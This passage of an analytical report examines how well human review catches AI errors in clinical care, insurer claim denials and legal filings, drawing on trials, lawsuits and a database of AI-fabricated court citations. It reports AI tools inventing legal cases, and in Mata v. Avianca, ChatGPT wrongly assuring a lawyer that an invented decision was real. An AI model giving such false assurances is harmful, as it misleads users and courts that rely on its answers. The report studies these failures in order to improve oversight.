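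Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but this result was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment matters because some clinics contributed patients mostly to one group. Kawangware, for instance, had 329 patients in the AI group and 24 in the other.

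The officers' recorded decisions did improve. Six family physicians reviewed records from 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis or treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. The decisions might have improved more if the officers had followed its advice more closely. The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of the advice mostly or entirely safe and appropriate, but officers followed it fully in only 20% of cases. The physicians judged the officer's response unjustified in 72% of cases.

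### Why a large trial can miss a benefit

The trial's 9,691 patients were too few to detect a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues had planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. If AI Consult prevented one failure in ten, the rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.8%. With 4,700 patients in each group, that would mean about 85 failures instead of 94, and chance alone often makes two such counts differ by more than nine. A trial would need about 146,000 patients, by the standard formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting that benefit, and more to account for patients who share a clinician.

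Hospitalisations and deaths are rarer still. Only 31 patients in the main analysis were hospitalised or died, and Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting a modest change in such events could take more than 100,000 patients. Alastair Denniston, a co-author, also notes in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many people who visit a primary care clinic have conditions that clear up by themselves, so even much better reasoning may change few outcomes. Fourteen days is also too short to see most of the benefit of, say, treating high blood pressure.

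The trial's estimated effect ranged from 13 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so AI Consult probably did not cause many additional failures. It could still cause rare, serious harms that a trial of this size would miss.

### A second opinion on the second opinion

It is unclear how far the better records in Kenya reflect better care, because a reviewer who reads only the record cannot see what the clinician missed or left out. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues addressed this problem at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026). Community health workers examined 660 patients, wrote a care plan for each, read an AI's comments and revised the plan. A clinic physician then examined each patient independently and provided the treatment. Later, the physician rated both versions of the health worker's plan without being told which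 was which.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and for 95% they said the AI had helped them provide better care. But the on-site physicians saw little improvement. They found errors in 64% of the original plans, and the AI's comments lowered that share by less than one percentage point, a difference that could be due to chance.

Academic physicians who read only the records of 59 selected patients found errors in 63% of the original plans, and the rate was 16 percentage points lower in the revised plans. But the on-site physicians again saw no significant improvement for the same patients.

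The researchers ran laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia on patients with relevant symptoms. The AI's comments led health workers to drop 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add 27 anaemia tests and 15 urine tests. Only one of the added anaemia tests and one of the added urine tests were positive. The health workers' treatment plans for these conditions did not improve significantly.

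Abaluck and colleagues could not determine which physicians were right. The academic physicians had more training and may have recognised long-term benefits, particularly from treating high blood pressure. The on-site physicians had met the patients and may have known why the advice would not help. Their disagreement is a reason for caution about the Kenyan results, because the improvements in decision quality there were also assessed from records. But the Kenyan clinicians were treating their own patients with a tool that Penda had refined over many months, so the Nigerian result does not rule out a real improvement in Kenya.

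The health workers rejected most of the AI's advice, but their choices about which recommendations to follow were only slightly better than chance. The researchers had GPT-5 classify each recommendation by whether it would bring the health worker's plan closer to the on-site physician's. The paper's counts imply that health workers followed 37% of the recommendations that would do so and 34% of those that would move the plan further away.

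### When does the clinician add accuracy?

A clinician who reviews an AI's answers improves accuracy only if they correct more errors than they introduce, as the CORA calculation showed. This is most likely when the clinician is more accurate than the AI, or can tell which cases the AI is likely to get wrong. In a keynote reported in *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard described a study of 227 radiologists. On average, AI did not make them more accurate at reading chest X-rays, because they gave its output too little weight. It helped most when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident.

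Rajpurkar therefore proposes that AI read the cases it is confident about and clinicians read the rest. In 2026, Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though those experiments may have differed in other ways. Under Rajpurkar's plan, nobody would catch an error that the AI made confidently, so the plan's safety depends on how often the AI's confident answers are wrong.

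A clinician can also improve the AI's answer without overruling it, by giving the AI better information. In Goh's trial, GPT-4 received a tidy summary of findings that clinicians had already collected, and Goh and colleagues warn against treating its high score as a reason to let it diagnose without a physician. In Kano, the AI gave somewhat better advice about laboratory tests when the researchers replaced the health worker's observations with the physician's. Giving an AI careful observations is safer than giving it a tentative diagnosis, which may mislead it.

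As models improve, clinicians gain more from using them but have fewer errors to correct. Medical Economics reported that OpenAI's 2025 model o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of a subset of those cases. Given this gap, a doctor who disagrees with the AI about such a case is usually wrong. Requiring the doctor to approve each diagnosis could make diagnoses less accurate, unless the doctor had information the AI lacked.

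*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question is whether physicians with AI outperform physicians without it, rather than whether they outperform AI alone, partly because regulations require human oversight. That is the right question for a hospital that must follow those regulations, but lawmakers cannot use the answer to determine whether the regulations make care more accurate.

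The stronger reply is that accuracy is only one reason to involve a person. Everett and colleagues expect views about human responsibility to shape how doctors and AI share the work, however capable AI becomes. A doctor can take on some other roles, such as explaining a diagnosis, without reducing accuracy. Making the doctor accountable may reduce it, because an accountable doctor needs the power to overrule the AI and will sometimes use that power wrongly. A hospital that wants an accountable doctor may therefore have to accept some extra errors, and it can estimate how many only if it also measures how the AI performs alone.

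## Why does review weaken in working hospitals and insurers?

Experiments usually give clinicians time to think. The physicians in Goh's trial had an hour for up to six cases. Reviewers at work often have much less time. They may also be under pressure to agree with the software, lack the necessary expertise, or lose skills they no longer use. The evidence for these causes is uneven. Lawsuits contain detailed allegations of rushed reviews at insurers, but no court has yet tested those allegations at trial. Researchers have only begun to measure whether AI makes doctors less skilled.

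### A second for each claim

American health insurers generally pay only for care they consider medically necessary. Cigna, one of the largest, has a system called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") that checks claims for common, fairly cheap tests and treatments after patients have had them. If the diagnosis on a claim is not one that Cigna's policy accepts for that procedure, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna and can approve the denial.

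ProPublica reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to documents it cited (as recounted in Hilton, 2025, *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). If those figures are right, the denials took about 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, the work of more than 70 full-time doctors over the same two months.

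Patients sued Cigna in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they allege that doctors rubber-stamped denials in batches without evaluating each claim. Cigna replies that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and that its medical directors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. It adds that they can work efficiently because the policies already specify when a service is necessary. Cigna also told Hilton's publication that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm". The case is still relevant to AI review because a doctor approves the result of an automatic check.

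Cigna's explanation for its doctors' efficiency leaves them little to contribute, because software can confirm equally well that a diagnosis is missing from a list. Doctors can't decide in a second whether a particular patient needed the test, because they must look at that patient's circumstances, as California's SB 1120 has required since 2025. Cigna says its directors can overturn a denial on appeal if they receive evidence that the test was necessary, but the careful review then happens only if the patient asks for it.

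Some of the patients' insurance plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. In March 2025, ruling on Cigna's motion to dismiss the case, Judge Dale Drozd rejected Cigna's reading of this requirement, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". A judge assumes at that stage that the factual allegations are true, and no court has found that Cigna's doctors merely pushed a button.

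Drozd dismissed the patients' claim for benefits under their plans, and removed three patients after Cigna submitted evidence that PxDx had not denied their claims. Other patients could continue to allege that Cigna had breached its duty to act in its members' interests and had broken California's unfair competition law. By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The two sides proposed that the patients apply by 29 October for class certification, which would let them represent everyone affected. The existing schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar suit, Snyder v. Cigna, is under way in Connecticut.

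### Pressure to agree

Reviewers with enough time may still have reasons to agree with the software. NaviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth, built nH Predict, which estimates how many days of care a patient will need after leaving hospital. It compares the patient with a database of about six million others, as the insurance critic Wendell Potter explains in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026). UnitedHealth has used nH Predict for Medicare Advantage, the private plans that Americans can choose instead of traditional Medicare.

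The lead plaintiff in the suit against UnitedHealth is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke a leg and an ankle in 2022 at age 91. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and the family then paid for nearly a year of care until Lokken died. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) summarises the suit as alleging that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to deny care in breach of its insurance agreements. UnitedHealth's subsidiary replies that nH Predict only supports care planning, and that qualified physicians decide what is medically necessary.

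Potter reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days nH Predict had projected, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a single 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours, though a target averaged over many patients would allow more variation. An employee with such a target might be formally free to depart from the prediction but have good reason not to, which Sterz and colleagues would call a pseudo-option.

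The court may eventually learn whether this happened. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* describes an order of 9 March 2026 that requires UnitedHealth to hand over performance reviews and pay data for the staff and medical directors who handled these claims, and to identify those who took part in denying coverage to 300 potential class members. The order does not decide whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts. The court cited a Senate subcommittee's finding that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That timing fits the allegation, but other changes at the company could also have raised the rate.

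The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" has weaker support. Potter traces it to the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of appealed denials were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. At those rates, about 20 of every 10,000 patients would appeal and 18 would win. That doesn't show how many of the other 9,980 denials were wrong, because patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal. Reversal rates are also high across Medicare Advantage, where appeals correct many errors but most denials are never appealed. In 2023, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of 3.2 million denials, and insurers reversed more than 80% of the denials appealed.

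The UnitedHealth suit continues on claims of breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to seek class certification and expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). These dates may have changed, because on 1 September the court let UnitedHealth amend its answer and told both sides to propose new deadlines (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

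NaviHealth also served the insurer Humana. Patients sued Humana in Kentucky on 12 December 2023, according to Georgetown Law's litigation tracker. Potter reported in September 2026 that Humana was still defending the case, which rests on very similar allegations.

Most published disputes about medical AI involve insurers or governments rather than doctors. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025) examined 31 database entries on American lawsuits and reported harms. Eleven of the 12 lawsuit entries involved clinical decisions, and in all 11 someone other than a physician had used the software, although the UnitedHealth and Cigna suits each appear twice. None of the 31 entries involved a claim against a physician for a decision made with AI. When tools intended for physicians worked badly, users complained and most of the tools were withdrawn.

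Incentives may explain part of this difference. A doctor has to deal with the results of a poor tool, while an insurer saves money when software wrongly denies a claim and the patient does not appeal. But the entries do not show that errors are rarer in clinics, because a patient who receives a wrong diagnosis may never learn that AI contributed to it.

Doctors can be under pressure to agree with an AI tool even when their employer has no preference. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes a specialist who examines a thyroid lump and considers it a harmless cyst, but the AI tool flags it as probably cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Rejecting it means documenting the reasons, reassuring the patient and risking blame if the tool is right. Agreeing is quicker and feels safer for a specialist with a full waiting room, although the patient may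 be worse off.

### Where specialists are scarce

An employer can give reviewers more time by hiring more of them, but some places have nobody to hire. Price (2025), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, concludes that policymakers rely too heavily on individual clinicians. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises the argument, which has five main steps:

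1. Medical AI needs oversight because it can fail when it moves to a new setting. One system detected pneumonia well at the hospital where its developers trained it but failed elsewhere, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease.
2. Regulators and hospitals can do some of the checking, but the FDA leaves part of it to clinicians, and small or poorly funded hospitals lack the staff to test software themselves.
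3. The remaining work falls on clinicians, who often know little about how AI fails and are most rushed in poorly funded hospitals.
4. AI could be most useful in those same places, because it can supply expertise they lack.
5. A rule that relies on an expert clinician therefore protects patients least where AI could help them most. If the rule requires an expert and none is available, patients lose the benefit of the AI altogether.

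Price wants the FDA and medical organisations to test how well AI performs with minimal clinician oversight, and wants experts to check random samples once a product is in use. Until then, hospitals should limit what they ask of clinicians and give them training and support.

The experiments on automation bias support Price's doubts about clinicians, but there is less evidence that software can safely work without them. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for studies of every AI device the FDA had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. The other devices may work well, but a hospital that drops human review of an untested device has no trial results to rely on. Lunde also warns that FDA clearance often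 leads to use in poorer countries, where the device may not have been tested on local patients. These findings support Price's call for better testing, but they are also a reason to test devices before removing the clinician.

One possible reply to Price is that the reviewer need not be a specialist. A nurse in a town without an ophthalmologist can confirm that a photograph is in focus and shows the right patient's eye, and can report symptoms that nobody entered into the software. Judging the diagnosis is harder. In the Nigerian study, community health workers were only slightly more likely to follow advice that improved their plans than advice that made them worse. A non-specialist can therefore make the information the AI receives more reliable, but probably cannot replace a specialist in checking its conclusions.

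Remote review preserves the specialist's expertise and works best when the specialist needs only an image and a short history. How far it helps depends on the number of specialists and how many cases they must check:

Patients covered per year = specialist hours per year ÷ (hours per check × share of patients checked)

Suppose an ophthalmologist has 1,500 hours a year for this work and spends three minutes on each photograph. The ophthalmologist could cover 30,000 people if every patient were checked, which might be enough for Price's town and several others. If the software cleared three-quarters of patients without review, the same ophthalmologist could cover 120,000, but would never see any disease the software missed in the patients it cleared.

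Remote review therefore weakens Price's argument where specialists exist but live too far from patients. It doesn't help much where a whole country has too few specialists, because better software cannot raise the limit of 30,000 patients while every patient needs a three-minute check. It also works poorly when the specialist needs to examine the patient in person. Where remote review is possible, specialists can read cases later in batches, so nobody has to be on call when the patient is seen.

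### Skills that fade

A reviewer also has to be able to find what the software misses. Bainbridge predicted in 1983 that operators would lose skills they no longer used, and a colonoscopy study has provided some clinical evidence of this. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared procedures done without AI, before and after Polish centres introduced it. Once doctors had become used to AI, they found adenomas in a smaller share of the patients they examined without it.

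The study was observational and mainly compared two periods. Patients, workloads or staffing may have changed between them, which could account for some or all of the fall. Even if AI caused it, the doctors may not have lost any ability. A doctor used to seeing marks on the screen might search less actively when there are none, and might recover after a few weeks without AI. A stronger test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then have all of them work without it.

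The study also did not measure how well doctors using AI catch the adenomas it misses. Suppose AI marks 90 of 100 adenomas and the doctor finds 70% of the other ten, for a total of 97. If the doctor's detection rate later fell to 50%, the total would fall only to 95. With the AI switched off, the doctor would find 50 instead of 70. Real figures would differ, since the adenomas that AI misses may be unusually hard to see, but the example shows why a hospital might not notice that its doctors' skills had declined until its software failed.

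Few researchers have measured such effects directly. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026), a review of reviews, still lists how to measure deskilling and over-reliance as a question for future studies. The Polish result is a good reason to monitor how doctors perform without AI, but it is not enough to predict how much skill other doctors will lose.

### After the software goes live

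Software may gradually become less accurate as a hospital's patients or equipment change. Like bias, this is hard to see in any one case, so somebody has to collect clinicians' corrections and look for patterns.

Hospitals may often neglect clinician oversight of AI after launch. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal mechanism for continuing that oversight once the system was in use. The review does not establish the title's claim that oversight ended, because researchers interested mainly in how a system was built may leave out how the hospital monitors it.

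Evidence from two AI deployments in the NHS is more direct. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* found that staff lacked a clear route for escalating disagreements between clinicians and the AI, and had few preset rules for monitoring or stopping the software. Such a rule might require suspending a skin cancer tool if it cleared more than two cancers per 1,000 lesions. Preparation for data protection and purchasing was more complete than for staff training, local testing and monitoring. The researchers caution that they did not test whether different assessors would give the same scores.

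Such gaps may exist partly because nobody knows whose job it is to fill them. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases where the law applies but responsibility for monitoring or correcting a system is unclear. For instance, a doctor might correctly reject the same kind of false alarm every week while nobody fixes the software, because the doctor assumes that the IT department has told the developer and the IT department assumes that the alarms are a clinical matter.

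Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's really in the loop?*, a viewpoint article in *The Lancet*, that human review of medical AI has become more a symbol than a safeguard. They give three connected reasons. AI can spread existing inequalities on a much larger scale than any one clinician could. A single reviewer, whom the rules treat as neutral, may miss harms to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. And clinicians lack the time and institutional support to question the software's output. In poorer countries, where clinicians have very large patient loads, Abulibdeh and colleagues consider it "structurally unrealistic and possibly risk-enhancing" to depend on a person always being available.

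They propose giving affected communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, moving liability from clinicians towards the organisations that build and use AI, and treating the AI as one voice in a clinical discussion. Suspension addresses a problem that better individual review cannot solve, because rejecting one biased result does not protect the next patient. It would still require somebody to collect results for different groups of patients, which hospitals seem to neglect.

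The physicians in the CORA experiment avoided about a third of the AI's errors, so clinical review is not always symbolic. But they had no patients waiting, and reviewers in a busy hospital may do worse.

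## Why do lawyers and judges miss AI errors that they are required to check?

A lawyer can usually check an AI's citation in a minute, whereas a doctor may need a biopsy to check an AI's diagnosis. Rule 11 and similar rules already require lawyers to check before they file. Yet courts around the world have issued more than 2,000 decisions about material that AI made up. In many of these cases nobody checked, but in others the errors reached the court even though somebody had.

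### From one case to more than two thousand

The first famous example was *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's lawsuit against an airline. In 2023 the passenger's lawyers relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a decision was real, and accepted its answer that it was. Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty and wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". Appeals courts now repeat that line to other lawyers, according to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

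Castel attached a copy of one invented decision to the ruling as a warning. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, at first loaded the invented decision's full text, including links to other fake cases, and took a few days to remove it. During those days, even a lawyer who searched a trusted database could have found the fake text.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, began collecting such decisions in April 2025. The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers and that most of the others involve people representing themselves. Langham (2026), in *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents*, took these American figures from the database:

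| American cases | 2025 | 2026, to 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| People representing themselves | 308 | 405 |
| Lawyers | 208 | 256 |
| Judges | 4 | 4 |
| Expert witnesses | 4 | 2 |
| Total, as published | 524 | 668 |
| Cases with a fine or other monetary sanction | 97 | 58 |
| Cases referred to disciplinary authorities | 59 | 21 |

Lawyers passed their 2025 total within seven months. The worldwide quarterly count has begun to fall, from 462 decisions in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin told Robert that better AI models largely explain the decline.

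Some of that decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held about 712 at the end of 2025. If 1,390 of the 2,334 decisions date from 2026, as Robert's quarterly figures imply, the other 944 are older. Charlotin must have added about 230 of those after 2025 ended, and will probably add more for recent quarters too. However, errors per AI-assisted filing may be falling faster than the count, because lawyers' use of AI is growing. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer trainees used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier.

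Nobody can calculate that rate, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI. Charlotin's database includes a decision if the court found or implied that someone relied on invented material and discussed it more than in passing. With a few exceptions, it excludes unproven allegations. It also leaves out errors that everyone missed, that a lawyer quietly corrected, or that sit in a contract no court has read. American cases are easier to find than cases from most other countries.

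Even lists of published American decisions differ. In early June 2026, UNC Law Library found 889 decisions on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw with a warning about suspect citations, while Charlotin had 1,058. The three use different criteria, and none is a complete count. Charlotin thinks hallucinations are not a major problem, given how much litigation there is, but the library finds it "somewhat chilling" that the known cases are only those in which somebody got caught.

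Most people caught by the courts are not fined. Judges imposed monetary sanctions in 19% of the American cases from 2025 and 9% of those from early 2026, though some of the later cases were still pending. The most common range was $1,000 to $5,000, but the largest penalties are far higher. Heise online's *AI hallucinations in court* reported that an Oregon federal court ordered one lawyer to pay more than $100,000. The number of cases kept growing despite publicity about sanctions. In April 2026, Charlotin described a day with ten cases from ten courts, in Michigan Public's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026).

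### Who gets caught?

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers, up to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, half were lawyers working alone and another 40% were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers. Small practices make up most of the profession, so these figures don't show that small firms check less carefully, but they fit many of the lawyers' accounts of heavy caseloads and few colleagues to share them. Some lawyers had not understood that AI tools could invent cases.

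Lawyers may not realise they are using AI. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior English prosecutor had cited an imaginary case to the High Court, apparently taken from an AI answer in an internet search (quoted in *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*, guestposter, 2026). Looking up the case would have prevented this, but a policy on approved AI tools might not have. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a British list of suspected and confirmed cases reached 100 that autumn.

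### How errors passed every check at Sullivan & Cromwell

Lack of resources cannot explain what happened at Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the richest law firms in the world. On 9 April 2026 it filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court, in a case connected with an alleged fraud at the Prince Group. Andrew Dietderich, who co-heads the firm's restructuring practice, apologised to the court nine days later. The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI Hallucinations in Filing by a Top Law Firm* (2026) reproduces the substance of Dietderich's letter, which describes three safeguards:

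1. Before lawyers could use generative AI, they had to complete two training modules, and the firm tracked whether they had. The training told them to "trust nothing and verify everything".
2. While using it, they had to check every answer and citation independently.
3. Whatever tools they had used, the firm also had a general process for reviewing citations.

The second safeguard failed because the people who prepared the motion did not follow the AI policy. The general review then missed the invented material. Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, on the other side of the case, noticed the errors, and Dietderich learned of them on 16 April. Lat's *An AI Screw-Up By... Sullivan & Cromwell?* reports that the list of corrections filled three single-spaced pages. The errors included misquotations of the Bankruptcy Code, wrong descriptions of authorities and a case that did not exist, according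 to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document*.

Dietderich did not explain who reviewed the citations or how. But the review also missed mistakes that people appear to have made without AI, which suggests that the review was poor, not just that the AI's errors were unusually convincing. The first two safeguards, the training and the independent check, depended on the same people. A lawyer who ignored the training would probably skip the independent check too, leaving the general review as the only real safeguard.

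Above the Law (2026) argues that there is no substitute for having a junior lawyer print out the cases and check them, and then having a more senior lawyer do "the exact same thing". If each independently catches 80% of errors, 4 errors in 100 get past both. But if the second lawyer assumes that the first did the job and just skims, close to 20 could get through.

Lawyers often assume that a colleague has checked the citations, so extra signatures on a filing may not add any checks. In a patent case, *Lexos Media v. Overstock*, five lawyers signed filings with citations that nobody had confirmed. The U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five had violated Rule 11. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reported that in a Delaware case from November 2026, a local lawyer received a colleague's brief at the last minute and filed it with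 AI errors.

A ban on AI may work no better than a policy on how to use it. ComplexDiscovery describes a firm that told a court it prohibited staff from drafting legal documents with AI and repeated the ban in annual training. The firm still filed a brief with bad citations, and the court struck out the whole brief.

### Real cases with false descriptions

Hicks, whose organisation, Free Law Project, runs a free citation lookup, matches four kinds of error to the check that catches each:

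| Error | What catches it |
|---|---|
| The case does not exist | A database lookup |
| The case is real but does not support the point | Reading the case |
| A later court has overturned the case | A citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with a decision |
| The argument harms the client | A lawyer who knows the client and the dispute |

Only the first and third checks are easy to automate. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* notes that skimming may not reveal that a case is misdescribed, since the case often concerns a related area of law. Physicians using CORA had the same difficulty when a cited passage was about the right disease but did not support the answer.

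A lawyer can miss AI errors even after an opponent points them out, as happened in a Delaware dispute over legal fees. According to the judge's account in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), the plaintiffs filed a brief on 22 January 2026 that their lawyer had revised with generative AI. Five days later, the defendants identified fabricated quotations and legal claims. The next day, the lawyer filed a corrected version that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases.

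The brief cited one of those cases, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the claim that people who manage a company for others nearly always have a financial stake aligned with it. The decision concerns someone's use of company money for personal benefit and contains no such claim, but the two topics sound alike to anyone who hasn't read it. The lawyer correctly said that the cited authorities were real, but also insisted, wrongly, that they supported the arguments.

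That lawyer, Richard Rollo, understood that AI makes things up but still did not read the decisions cited in the brief. According to Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, Rollo chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was testing the AI search tool Perplexity Enterprise for it. Rollo left the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without confirming the authorities. The court ordered Rollo to pay $2,500 but did not order more AI training, because Rollo already helped provide it at the firm.

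### How often do legal research tools make mistakes?

Pfefferkorn found the AI tool named in only 34 of the 114 cases. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of those, but Westlaw's tools appeared in six and Lexis's in three. Lawyers might expect these legal products to be safer because they use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a database of real decisions and write an answer based on what they find.

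AI legal research tools still make errors. In a 2025 article, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested several of them with about 200 legal questions. UNC Law Library reports the hallucination rates as 17% to 33%. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it, so the rates cover much more than invented cases. At the lower rate, a lawyer who asked ten questions would have an 84% chance of getting at least one such answer, if the errors were independent.

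Those tests took place in 2024, and the companies have since changed their products. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI tools, found in October 2025 that four AI products scored between 74% and 78% on legal research questions, compared with 69% for a group of lawyers. The score combined accuracy with the quality of the sources and the presentation, so it isn't comparable to Stanford's error rates. It does suggest that lawyers who do the research themselves often make mistakes too.

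Recent AI tools still make errors in legal work. Charlotin's database includes decisions from late April 2026 about fabricated cases in filings by lawyers who had used products from Lexis and CoCounsel, the legal assistant owned by Westlaw's parent company. Hicks also describes a November 2026 test by the legal AI company Harvey, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A reviewer could confirm every citation in such a brief without noticing a concession that could lose the case.

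The best evidence on how people work with these tools comes from *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), a randomised trial by Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues. Law students completed six realistic tasks, such as drafting a persuasive letter and analysing a complaint. They did some without AI, some with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, and some with Vincent AI, a legal tool that retrieves real sources. Both tools improved the quality of the work, and in five of the six tasks they also raised productivity (quality relative to time spent) by 34% to 140%.

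The students' work with o1-preview contained some hallucinations that they had not removed, while their work with Vincent AI contained about as many as work done without AI. People who use a tool that gives them sources to check may therefore end up with no more invented material than they would produce alone. But no client or judge depended on the students' work. A practising lawyer might check more carefully, or have less time to check.

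### Does checking cost as much as the AI saves?

If lawyers must verify everything an AI tool produces, the tool might save them nothing. Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer in New Zealand, made this argument in 2025 under the name "verification-value paradox". As AI makes drafting faster, the duty to verify grows to match, so the net benefit is often negligible. In terms of time:

Net saving = time without AI − (time with AI + time spent checking)

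Suppose AI cuts the time a lawyer needs to research and write a motion citing 20 decisions from ten hours to four. Looking up whether the decisions exist takes 20 minutes, so the lawyer still saves over five and a half hours. If the lawyer instead reads the relevant parts of each decision, at 15 minutes each, the check takes five hours and the saving falls to one. If a second lawyer then repeats the reading, as Above the Law recommends, the firm spends four hours more than it would have without AI.

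The figures are invented, but they show why the quick check is tempting. Langham (2026) reports that one firm caught filing AI errors now requires a copy of the underlying opinion for every quotation. This rule makes the slow check harder to skip, but it adds work.

But the last step of the calculation is biased against AI, because careful firms also have a second person check citations in briefs written without it. If that check takes five hours either way, the motion takes 15 hours without AI and 14 with it. The first lawyer's reading doesn't really add time either. A lawyer who works without AI reads a case before deciding to cite it, and that time is part of the original ten hours. AI lets the lawyer cite a case before reading it, or without ever reading it, so much of what looks like checking is the original research moved to the end of the job, where it is easiest to skip.

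The argument is also weaker for tasks whose results are quick to verify. Finding a precedent on an obscure point may take a lawyer hours without AI, but reading one that AI has found takes only minutes. There is also little to verify when AI shortens a letter that the lawyer wrote or suggests questions for a witness. For large sets of documents, ABA Opinion 512 accepts that a lawyer may test a sample. The argument is strongest for a long brief full of unfamiliar cases, because each sentence could contain a different kind of error.

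Schwarcz and colleagues' results are evidence against a general paradox, because the time they measured included whatever checking the students did. However, students using o1-preview left hallucinations in their work, so they had not checked everything, and doing so would have reduced the gain. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* cites a survey of 657 in-house lawyers, 59% of whom reported no savings from their outside firms' use of AI. Checking might have used up the time saved, but the firms might also have kept the savings or not used AI much.

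When a lawyer skips the check, the work shifts to the opposing side and then to the judge's staff, who have to search for cases that don't exist. Courts sometimes order the lawyer to reimburse opponents for the hours they spent identifying fabricated citations, as *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street* (Barago, 2026) describes.

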